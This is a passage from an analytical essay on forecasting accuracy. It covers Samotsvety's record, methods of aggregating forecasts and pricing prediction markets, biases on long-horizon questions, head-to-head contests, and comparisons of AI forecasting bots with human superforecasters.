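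On Manifold he turned 1,000 units of play money into 8,420. Some of his biggest profits came from trading basketball markets toward real-money betting odds. To do this, he had to notice when the odds differed, but he didn't need his own view about basketball.

His results in contests about AI were ordinary. He came 70th of 146 in Arising Intelligence 2022, on the forecasting site Hypermind, after missing badly on two questions. In Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament he came 15th, which he called "not great" for the number of people taking part. He thought that tournament mainly tested skill at extrapolating trends, and in at least one round he forgot to allow for seasonal swings in the number of papers published. Two contests are too few to show that he is worse at forecasting AI than politics. But because of them, his first place on INFER, where many questions were about AI papers,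 funding and jobs, is weak support for his forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

The two misses were on language-model benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Models improved on both much faster than Lifland and the rest of the crowd expected. Lifland thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to the field, and had given too little weight to how quickly models had come to score well on earlier language benchmarks. He then moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

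He won two Metaculus tournaments on the pandemic, but he also repeatedly underestimated its later waves because he relied on what he called a naive model of herd immunity. On a Metaculus question about when US deaths would pass one million, he put his forecast as late as the site allowed and lost 212 points.

Few forecasters publish their failures in this detail. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told Vox that he admired Samotsvety's "commitment to scoring their own accuracy", which he called very rare among institutions.

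### Three winners and a larger group

Samotsvety compiled its own record, but the main results came from a platform it did not control. Outsiders can still check members' individual rankings, listed by username, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. The team scores are harder to confirm because the original links required an account, and Samotsvety posted a screenshot of the 2021 table instead.

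It matters more whose record this is, because three people won the team competitions but eight contributed to the group's January 2023 forecast of when AGI would arrive. Members have joined through friendships as well as on the strength of their forecasting scores. In the AGI forecast, Samotsvety cautioned that its record came "mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months". It added that members who find AI important might have been more likely to take part.

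The members also disagree with each other. In 2022, Samotsvety asked eleven of them for the chance of AGI within twenty years, and their answers ranged from 10% to 70%. A strong team record supports at most the combined figure, and the three winners never competed on a question that looked twenty years ahead.

Some of Samotsvety's best-known forecasts can now be scored. In October 2022 the group put a 16% chance on Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and Russia did not use one. The forecast's Brier score is 0.026 on the 0-to-1 scale. A 2% forecast would have scored better, at 0.0004, but one outcome is far too little evidence to show which figure was more reasonable.

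The record has hardly grown since. Most of the members' entries date from May 2023 and the newest from April 2024. Samotsvety's list has no new scored team result after the INFER seasons, apart from Scott Alexander's 2023 contest. INFER's successor has closed. Nobody can score the group's October 2024 forecasts of catastrophes until 2034, unless one of the catastrophes happens first.

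## How platforms combine forecasts and reward distant ones

Samotsvety can ask its members for their probabilities in the same week and combine them. Metaculus combines forecasts from hundreds of users, some of whom have not looked at the question for years, and a market's probability depends on who is trading. The same beliefs can produce quite different overall probabilities under each method. The methods also reward accuracy differently, and the reward for correctly forecasting events decades away can be close to nothing.

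### Five forecasts, combined in different ways

Suppose five people forecast whether some technology will exist by 2040. Their answers, from oldest to newest, are 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 30%. The average is 25%, and the median, the middle answer by size, is 20%.

Metaculus's community prediction is a weighted median that favours recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With five people, the weights are about 9%, 14%, 19%, 25% and 32% of the total. Metaculus then adds up the weights from the lowest forecast to the highest, and the community prediction is the forecast that brings the total past half. If the five forecasts are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, with 30% the newest and 60% the second newest, the lowest three hold 43% of the weight. The 30% forecast brings the total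 to 75%, so the community prediction is 30%. It would still be 30% if the highest forecast were 99% instead of 60%.

On a question about a date, Metaculus applies the same recency weights to each person's whole probability distribution, and the headline date is the median of the combined distribution. If all 1,900 or so forecasts on the AGI question still stand, the most recent 60 hold about half the weight, so the headline date depends on recent forecasts much more than the size of the crowd suggests.

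Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. For this one, it also weighted forecasters by their past performance and then "extremised" the result, which means moving it further from 50%. One argument for extremising is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. If five people have five different reasons to think an event unlikely, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them.

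The model was proprietary, but a simplified version shows the steps. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the logarithm. If the people who said 5% and 20% have the best records and count three times as much as the others, the weighted average of the log odds corresponds to a probability of 15%. Multiplying that average by 1.5 extremises the forecast to 7%, less than a quarter of the community prediction.

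In practice the two aggregates were much closer. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 for a longer period. Skill weighting seemed to help more on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI (0.182 against 0.207), but the plain community prediction did slightly better on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities. Extremising made some forecasts worse because the crowd was already overconfident. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and today's community prediction gives no extra weight to people with good records.

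A small team can instead take the geometric mean of its members' odds. For N members with odds o₁ to o_N, this is

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N),

and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o). The five forecasts have odds of 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 1.5 and 0.429. Their geometric mean is 0.248, which gives a probability of 20%. The methods differ most when one person gives a very low answer:

| Method | 5%, 10%, 20%, 60%, 30% | With 0.1% in place of 5% |
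|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 24% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Community prediction | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% | 10% |
| Skill-weighted and extremised | 7% | 1% |

A forecast of 0.1% is a far stronger claim than one of 5%, and the geometric mean fully reflects that difference. This helps if the forecaster has good reasons, but in a team of seven or eight it also lets one overconfident member pull the result down a long way. Forecasters often give probabilities this low for catastrophes and distant technologies, so the choice of formula matters more for those questions than for a close election.

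### What a market price measures

A market combines beliefs through trades. Kalshi uses an order book, as Le explains in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). If one trader offers 30 cents for "Yes" and another offers 70 cents for "No", the exchange can match them and later pay the whole dollar to whoever was right. News reports often treat the latest price as a probability.

Other markets use an automated trader that always quotes a price. Under a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, the price of "Yes" after traders have bought y "Yes" shares and n "No" shares is

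e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b determines how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and the price stands at 50%. A trader who believes the chance is 70% can buy 85 "Yes" shares for 51 units, which moves the price to 70%. The trader gains 34 units if the event happens and loses 51 if it doesn't. Those amounts are 100 times the change in log score from replacing a 50% forecast with a 70% one, so the market pays people for improving on its last forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which used data from a multi-year forecasting competition, found that markets of this kind were more accurate than order books.

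Neither design measures the average trader's belief. If the five forecasters have $100 each and bet cautiously, each maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price settles at 25 cents, the average of their beliefs. If the person who believes 60% has $600 instead, the price rises to 42.5 cents, although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone has $100 and stakes all of it on the side that looks better to them, the price is 30 cents. A price reflects beliefs weighted by money and by willingness to take risks. Le cites a 2006 result by the economist Charles Manski that the price need not equal the average belief.

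### The platforms' published accuracy

Published Brier scores vary widely, even for a single platform. Metaculus publishes its own figures, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports others from a comparison of the Metaculus community with three AI models. Manifold publishes a score on its *Calibration* page. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* covers thousands of markets on that exchange. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) used a smaller set from Brier.fyi, an independent site that matches similar questions across platforms. The report is Hypermind's own, so he was comparing his platform with its rivals.

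| Platform | Questions or markets | Brier score (0-to-1 scale) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 568 | 0.084 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| Metaculus community, 2021 | not given | 0.108 | Metaculus |
| Manifold, December 2025 | not given | 0.174 | Manifold |
| Polymarket | 7,661 | 0.025 | *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* |
| Polymarket, market midpoint | 259 | 0.165 | Servan-Schreiber |
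| Kalshi, market midpoint | 183 | 0.199 | Servan-Schreiber |
| Hypermind, market midpoint | 1,141 | 0.119 | Servan-Schreiber |

The table can't be used to rank the platforms, because the scores depend on which questions were sampled and how they were scored. Polymarket's two scores differ by a factor of more than six. The larger sample probably contains easier questions and leaves out markets that Polymarket voided. Servan-Schreiber used questions of general interest and took the price halfway through each market's life, when the outcome was often still in doubt. Kalshi's score also improved from 0.199 to 0.151 when he adjusted for Hypermind's mix of subjects, which includes few sports markets.

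Polymarket's best-known accuracy claim is even harder to interpret. Jakobson's *Polymarket is Up to 94% Accurate In Predicting Outcomes* reported a data analyst's finding that the site was 90% accurate a month ahead and 94% accurate four hours before an event. A percentage like this usually measures how often the favourite won, not calibration, so it rises when more of the contests are lopsided.

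The platforms do well on calibration. Metaculus' community prediction is well calibrated, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*. Servan-Schreiber found that the average gap between market prices and how often the events happened was 1.6 percentage points on Kalshi, 1.8 on Hypermind and 2.0 on Polymarket. Kalshi's figure covers 347,373 markets, but 88% of them were priced between 45% and 50% halfway through their life, and many were short-term contracts close to a coin flip. Manifold's prices lean towards "Yes". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found them about 8 points too high early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution.

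The fairest overall comparison is in *Calibration City*, by the creator of Brier.fyi, who writes as wasabipesto. Of the 931 markets he had matched, 62% were within 30 percentage points of the right answer a month before closing, which means a Brier score of 0.09 or better for each. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and Metaculus was best on scientific topics. Very little of this evidence concerns technology. Servan-Schreiber's data include about 28 Polymarket markets and 37 Kalshi markets on science, technology and health combined.

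Long-dated questions can also distort a calibration chart. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 were scheduled to resolve after that month, but removing them visibly changed the curve. A question due to close in 2040 can already have resolved if the event has happened, but it stays open if the event hasn't. Counting only resolved questions therefore makes the crowd look as if it underestimated change.

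### Why a mispriced distant event can stay mispriced

Manifold argues that markets are accurate because experts who knew better could make a lot of money by correcting the price. This argument is much weaker when traders must wait ten years for the money.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years and "Yes" trades at 15 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy "No" for 85 cents and expects to receive 95 cents on average. The expected gain is 11.8%, but spread over ten years it is about 1.1% a year:

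(0.95/0.85)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.011.

Even a trader certain that the event won't happen would earn only 1.6% a year by betting against it. If a bond pays 4%, that trader and anyone less certain are better off buying the bond, so the price can stay three times too high.

The same error would be worth correcting if the event were due in a year. For a true chance of 5%, the last column shows how high "Yes" must go before buying "No" is expected to match the bond:

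| Years to resolution | Expected yearly return on "No" at 85 cents | "Yes" price at which "No" matches a 4% bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 9 cents |
| 5 | 2.2% | 22 cents |
| 10 | 1.1% | 36 cents |
| 20 | 0.6% | 57 cents |

The effect is lopsided because betting against an unlikely event ties up most of a dollar, while betting on it ties up only a few cents. The price of an unlikely event can therefore end up too high. The price of a very likely event can stay too low, because buying "Yes" at 85 cents also ties up most of a dollar. In both cases, the price ends up too close to 50%.

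Discounting pushes the price to 15 cents only if somebody wants to buy "Yes" at that price, perhaps an enthusiast or a person who likes long odds. Traders can also sell before the question resolves. If the price of "Yes" falls to 5 cents within a year, a trader who bought "No" at 85 cents can sell it at 95 cents and keep the full 11.8%. But that profit depends on other people correcting the price, and they face the same poor return.

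Interest on open positions can raise the trade's expected return above the bond's. If the exchange pays 4% a year on the 85 cents, and the trader reinvests the interest at the same rate, it adds about 41 cents over ten years. The expected total is then $1.36, a return of 4.8% a year, which is 0.8 points more than the bond. At 3% interest the return is only 3.9%, slightly less than the bond. An exchange therefore has to pay nearly the full market rate to make this correction worthwhile. Even then the reward is small for someone who risks losing the whole stake and has to trust that the exchange will exist in ten years.

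Markets do show a bias of this kind. Le cites a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, as evidence that the favourite-longshot bias, in which likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, gets worse as the time to expiry grows. Le then tested 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the price.

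When a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts more than a month from closing, it was 1.73. If a is zero, a slope of 1.73 means that a contract priced at 15 cents has about a 5% chance of paying out, the same error as in the worked example.

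The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because waiting a month or two costs a trader very little. At 4% a year, two months' interest on 85 cents is about half a cent, far too little to explain a ten-point error. Le lists other possible causes, including traders' appetite for risk and misjudged probabilities, and estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes could be noise. Entertainment contracts did not show this compression at long range. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that calibration in sports markets changes with the time left.

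These results have little bearing on forecasts about AGI in 2040. Le's longest category covers everything over one month. None of the six subjects in the Kalshi data is technology, and Le put Polymarket's technology launches in a miscellaneous group outside the main comparison. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect larger errors over ten years, but these studies don't measure them.

### Distant questions on points-based sites

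Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, which is an advantage over markets on long-range questions, where a bet could tie up money until 2040. Metaculus compares its forecasters to Wikipedia editors and says that many take part for the pleasure of being right and contributing to a public resource. It also offers prizes, medals and yearly rankings, which mostly reward forecasts on questions that resolve soon.

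One of those rankings adds up each person's baseline scores, which Metaculus says recognises people who contribute to many questions. The median baseline score on a yes-or-no question was +17 in late 2023, so fifty forecasts with that score would earn about 850 points. The most anyone can earn on a question about a date is 183, however many weeks they spend on it. Someone trying to climb the ranking would therefore gain more from answering fifty short-term questions than from working on the AGI question.

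A forecaster who answers a distant question gets no feedback until it resolves, and Metaculus cannot tell who is good at such questions.

A delayed score also gives people a reason to shade their answers. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a proper scoring rule stops being proper if forecasters care less about later rewards and receive their score when the event happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening soon and another 10% chance of happening later. Let E be its total probability, P the probability that it happens soon, and r the extra value that the forecaster puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, the best answer is

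(E + Pr)/(1 + Pr).

If early points are worth twice as much as late ones, r is 1 and the best answer is 27%, although the true probability is 20%.

The same reasoning leads forecasters to give dates that are too early. Suppose someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, with a median 20 years away. If the site awards a single log score on arrival and the forecaster discounts points by 5% a year, their best answer has a median about 8 years away. Few volunteers make such calculations, but Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance of early events.

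Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zero, which fixes the averaging problem that Sempere and Lawsen identified but doesn't make forecasters more patient. Hoga and Lehmann considered four possible solutions to impatience and concluded that the problem is inherently hard to solve. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers.

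Old forecasts are also a problem, because an answer from 2021 stays in the community prediction until its author changes or withdraws it, although the recency weights reduce its influence. Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast automatically, after a reminder email, once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster confirms it or has chosen a different setting. On the AGI question, which closes in 2199, that would take nearly 18 years.

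## Contests in which teams and platforms answered the same questions

Samotsvety's scores on Foretell, the Metaculus community's Brier score and Polymarket's accuracy figures come from different questions, so we can't use them to judge which of the three forecasts best. We could judge that from a contest in which everyone answers the same questions at the same time, so that nobody benefits from later news. Ideally the contestants would also put in equal effort, though that is hard to arrange between a website and an individual.

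Scott Alexander's blog has held a contest of this kind every year since 2022. In 2023, Samotsvety, dozens of superforecasters, Manifold and Metaculus all forecast the same fifty events.

### The 2023 contest

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* describes a contest with two rounds. In January 2023 about 3,300 readers gave probabilities for fifty yes-or-no questions about that year, such as whether Joe Biden would be the leading candidate in the Democratic primary. In this first round, called "Blind Mode", they could not see anyone else's answers and could spend at most five minutes on each question. Alexander then published all the answers, and 460 people entered the second round, "Full Mode", which ran into February. They could study the published forecasts, check prediction markets, apply any formula and take as long as they liked.

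Alexander ranked teams and platforms by the percentage of entrants they outscored. The table also includes the results Astral Codex Ten gave for the 2022 contest. That comparison covered 61 of the contest's 71 questions.

| Forecast | 2022 percentile (508 entrants) | 2023 percentile (about 3,300 entrants) |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
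| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold) |
| Samotsvety | not ranked | 98th |
| Metaculus | not ranked | 99.5th |

The 56 superforecasters who took part in 2023 did well individually, but their averaged forecast did much better. It also beat the average of all entrants, a group nearly sixty times as large. Manifold's markets drew about 150 traders each, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done. Alexander found this surprising and suggested that someone check the calculation.

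Samotsvety scored in the 98th percentile, so roughly 66 of the 3,300 entrants did better. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges two weaknesses in this result. First, one member made the forecasts and ran them by the others, who raised no objections, so the entry didn't test the pooled forecasts for which Samotsvety is best known. A full team effort might have done better. Second, legal reasons kept the group from entering the contest, so it sent in its forecasts later, and Alexander took it on trust that they dated from January.

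Metaculus beat every other group and platform, and only about 16 individual entrants scored higher. Its entry appears, from Alexander's description, to have been the skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction, which the site has since retired. The simpler community prediction has generally been nearly as accurate.

Alexander concluded that Metaculus usually beats prediction markets, superforecasters, the crowd average and, probably, Samotsvety. He thought that most people who outscored it had been lucky and would fall back the next year. One possible exception was Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, who finished seventh in 2022 and behind only four people in 2023. Karger entered Full Mode and started from Manifold's prices and the forecasts of superforecasters whose answers on share prices and Bitcoin looked sensible, then adjusted the results by his own judgement.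 He gave less weight to the superforecasters' January answers where recent news had made them out of date. This was good forecasting, but entrants in Blind Mode could not do the same.

### How much fifty questions can settle

Five of the fifteen top finishers in the 2022 contest entered again in 2023. They averaged the 88th percentile, which would have been about 395th place. Alexander inferred that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that the rest of their success is luck.

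Five people are a small sample, but their result fits data from the Good Judgment Project. The top fifteen of 508 are the best 3%, and on a bell curve such a group averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The 88th percentile is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the returning winners kept about half of their lead. The project's year-to-year correlation of 0.65 becomes 0.52 when adjusted for contests of 71 and 50 questions, so we would expect winners to keep about half.

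The same shortage of questions weakens Alexander's ranking of the platforms. By the sample-size formula given earlier, fifty independent questions are enough to detect an error of about 25 percentage points on events with a 30% chance. Metaculus and Samotsvety probably differed by much less than that on most questions. The contest also used Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, under which one surprise can outweigh many small advantages. Suppose one team gives 20% to an event, another gives 10%, and the event happens. The first team gains 69 points on the second, which must then average 1.4 points better on the other 49 questions to catch up. One such surprise in 2023 was Bitcoin's rise from around $16,500 to $43,000, as few entrants had expected it to end the year above $30,000.

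The 2022 results are a good reason to be careful about judging from one contest. Prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants, which on that contest alone would have put them first among the methods. Astral Codex Ten notes that most of those markets were tiny, with fewer than ten participants each on Manifold, and suggests that larger markets might win easily in 2023. The larger markets fell to the 89th percentile that year. Some of the change could reflect a different field of entrants, but a drop of ten percentiles despite many more traders probably also reflects a good deal of luck in 2022 or bad luck in 2023.

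In both years, an average of superforecasters' predictions beat at least 95% of entrants and did far better than the median superforecaster. This is the safest conclusion to draw from the two contests. The order of Metaculus, Samotsvety and the superforecasters' average at the top in 2023 is much less certain, so Alexander was right to say "probably".

The percentiles also depend on who else entered and how they played. The Blind Mode winner, a data analyst, had no formal forecasting experience, relied on intuition and skipped some questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323*. The best entrant to answer all fifty questions finished eighth. The organisers later found an ambiguity in the scoring criteria, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* lists a different set of winners under the other interpretation.

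### The 2024 and 2025 contests

Metaculus took over running the contest in 2024. Entrants could keep updating their forecasts, but Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) counted only the forecasts in place on 21 January. The winners Alexander profiled in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* included two quantitative traders in London and a German economics student who was working as a croupier. One of the traders had only dabbled in forecasting before, and said he had put much more effort into explicit modelling this time.

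The 2025 edition had 36 questions, fewer than either of Alexander's first two contests. Peter Wildeford, who helps lead two research organisations in the effective altruism movement, came first of 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. He had also come 20th of 508 in 2022 and 65th in Blind Mode in 2023. Luck is a poor explanation for three such results, though first place on 36 questions would be weak evidence of skill on its own. Two AI systems finished 9th and 11th in the 2025 contest.

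Neither announcement ranks Samotsvety, Metaculus or the superforecasters as a group, so these editions don't show whether the 2023 order held. Alexander had also hoped to arrange a fair comparison with Polymarket, which he believes is usually less accurate than Metaculus, but he never got around to it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*.

### Metaculus against Manifold

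The evidence comparing Metaculus and Manifold is better because a bot had copied some Metaculus questions to Manifold. A Metaculus employee compared forecasts on 64 of these questions that had resolved, using only the period when both versions were open. The Metaculus community was more accurate, with a time-averaged Brier score of 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. In a test that paired the two sites' scores on each question, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was about 1 in 7,600.

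Those odds are too extreme, because the test treats the questions as independent even though many of them concerned the war in Ukraine. The person who ran the bot also picked the questions by personal preference, mainly from subjects that interested the Metaculus community. Metaculus had far more forecasters on most of the questions, and some of the Manifold markets may have had only a handful of trades.

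The 2023 contest partly fills this gap. Manifold opened markets on all fifty questions, each with at least 80 participants, and Metaculus still finished well ahead. Both comparisons are imperfect, but since they both favor Metaculus, it is reasonable to trust it over Manifold on short-term questions. We can't infer from them how well Polymarket or Kalshi, where traders bet real money, would do.

### AI forecasters as rivals

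The newest entrants are AI systems, usually a general language model with added software that searches the news, runs several lines of research and combines the results. Metaculus tests them against people in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten of the site's paid Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. The bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, to avoid picking bots that had been lucky against the Pros. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two.

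The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, but the gap had nearly closed by 2026. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The figures up to mid-2025 come from Metaculus, and the latest come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
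| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

On Metaculus's peer score, a gap of 20 points is like one team giving 61% to something that happens while the other gives 50%. A gap of 0.26 points is like 50.13% against 50%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that if the teams were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not establish that they are equally accurate, because the data are also compatible with a true lead of five points for either side.

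Individually, people still did slightly better than bots. Four of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A small group chosen for its accuracy did better than all the bots combined, as the superforecasters did against all entrants combined in Alexander's contests.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the first two places in spring 2026, on about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. The rankings change a lot from one Cup to the next,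 and only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer.

A forecaster's percentile depends heavily on who else entered. One of Metaculus's own bots, which ran an ordinary model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with less specialised software, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it beat fewer than half of them. The percentiles from Alexander's contests should be read with the same caution, because most entrants spent five minutes or less on each question.

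The other main comparison is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, so the difference between that system and the superforecasters is far from statistically significant. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which generally need more judgement than questions generated from economic or financial data.

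ForecastBench has a weakness that FutureEval avoids. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the newest systems have not answered the same questions at the same time as the people they are compared with. A statistical model adjusts for the difference, but the institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

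Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the finding. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that some of the supposed judgement questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database. It also says that nobody has checked whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repackage market prices. The second objection has some support. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

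FutureEval is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that the best bots nearly match very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

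### Short horizons and few questions about technology

No team or platform in these contests waited longer than about a year for an answer. Each of Alexander's contests asks about events within a single calendar year. FutureEval's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and a new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts.

Few of the questions in these contests concern what a technology will be able to do. The 2023 contest included a question on whether SpaceX's Starship would reach orbit, but others covered inflation, Bitcoin, Biden's approval rating and the use of nuclear weapons. FutureEval includes technology and AI among its 17 subjects. The two questions Metaculus gives as typical are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Both are about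 technology companies, and someone could forecast either well from sales figures and financial news.

In July 2026, Alexander tried a longer-range question, asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. That would need new vaccines, nasal sprays or air-cleaning equipment. He reports in Astral Codex Ten that the systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and that a human superforecaster told him 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040.

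## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

People usually forecast an event better as it gets closer, because they have seen more relevant news. Yet when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sorted 47,548 forecasts from the website PredictionBook by horizon, those made more than five years ahead had the best (lowest) Brier scores, averaging 0.140, compared with 0.162 for those made less than a year ahead. The two groups of forecasts were about different questions, and the distant ones were probably easier to score well on, so the result doesn't show that distant events are easier to predict.

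### Why distant questions can get better scores

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about close contests due in three months, and 50 resolve "yes". At the start, the forecaster gives 80% to 50 of the contests, of which 40 resolve "yes", and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 do. The same person answers 100 questions about unlikely changes within five years, such as a country leaving the European Union. The forecaster cannot tell which changes are likelier and gives each one 5%, and five of them happen.

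A week before each deadline, the forecaster knows more. On the contests, the forecasts are now 90% and 10%, and the events happen at those rates. On the five-year questions, the forecaster gives 60% to the five changes that happen and 1% to the rest. The last column of the table gives the score for answering every question with the base rate, which is the share of such events that happen.

| Invented questions | "Yes" outcomes | Brier score at opening | Brier score a week before the deadline | Score for stating the base rate |
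|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 close contests, due in three months | 50 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 100 unlikely changes, due in five years | 5 | 0.0475 | 0.008 | 0.0475 |

The forecaster easily beat the base rate on the three-month contests but did not beat it on the five-year questions, even though the five-year forecasts look more than three times as accurate when the questions opened. Someone who answered "no" to every five-year question would have scored 0.05. On both sets of questions, the forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached.

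niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, calls the first kind of comparison "between questions" and the second "within questions". An analyst can also pool every forecast regardless of its question, as Rethink Priorities did with PredictionBook, but that mixes the two effects. A trend in pooled data can run opposite to the trend inside every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Rethink Priorities considers it a very plausible explanation for the PredictionBook scores.

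Comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same question is fairer than comparing forecasts across questions, because the event stays the same. But the comparison covers only the time the question was open, so a two-year question can't be used to measure how well anyone forecasts ten years ahead.

Long-range questions aren't necessarily easy. Hypermind's markets often run for many months or years, and 62% of its yes-or-no markets resolved "no". Servan-Schreiber calculates that always betting on "no" would have earned a Brier score of 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The better scores for long-range questions on other sites therefore depend on what their users choose to ask.

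### Records from PredictionBook and Metaculus

PredictionBook is a hobbyists' site that opened in 2008. Its users write their own questions, and anyone can rule on the outcome. Charles Dillon, who did the analysis for Rethink Priorities as a volunteer, found forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions:

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if the forecasts were calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
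| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column depends only on the probabilities people stated, and is lower when they are closer to 0% or 100%. The gap between the last two columns is 0.022 to 0.024 in every row, so the long-range probabilities were hardly any more reliable. The long-range scores are better almost entirely because people gave more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones.

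Events also happened less often than users expected, and the bias grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the data from forecasters with at least 25 forecasts. It lowers a 60% forecast to 55% when the horizon is under a year, and to 41% when it is more than five years. He treats these corrections as a rough guide to the direction of the error, and suggests that people neglect base rates because it feels wrong to give a plausible-sounding event a very low probability.

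Leaving out unresolved questions probably doesn't explain this finding. That omission leaves too many "yes" outcomes in the data, as we saw with Metaculus's calibration chart, so the true bias may be larger. A bigger concern is that just 76 users made 68% of the forecasts, and one of them made 4,301.

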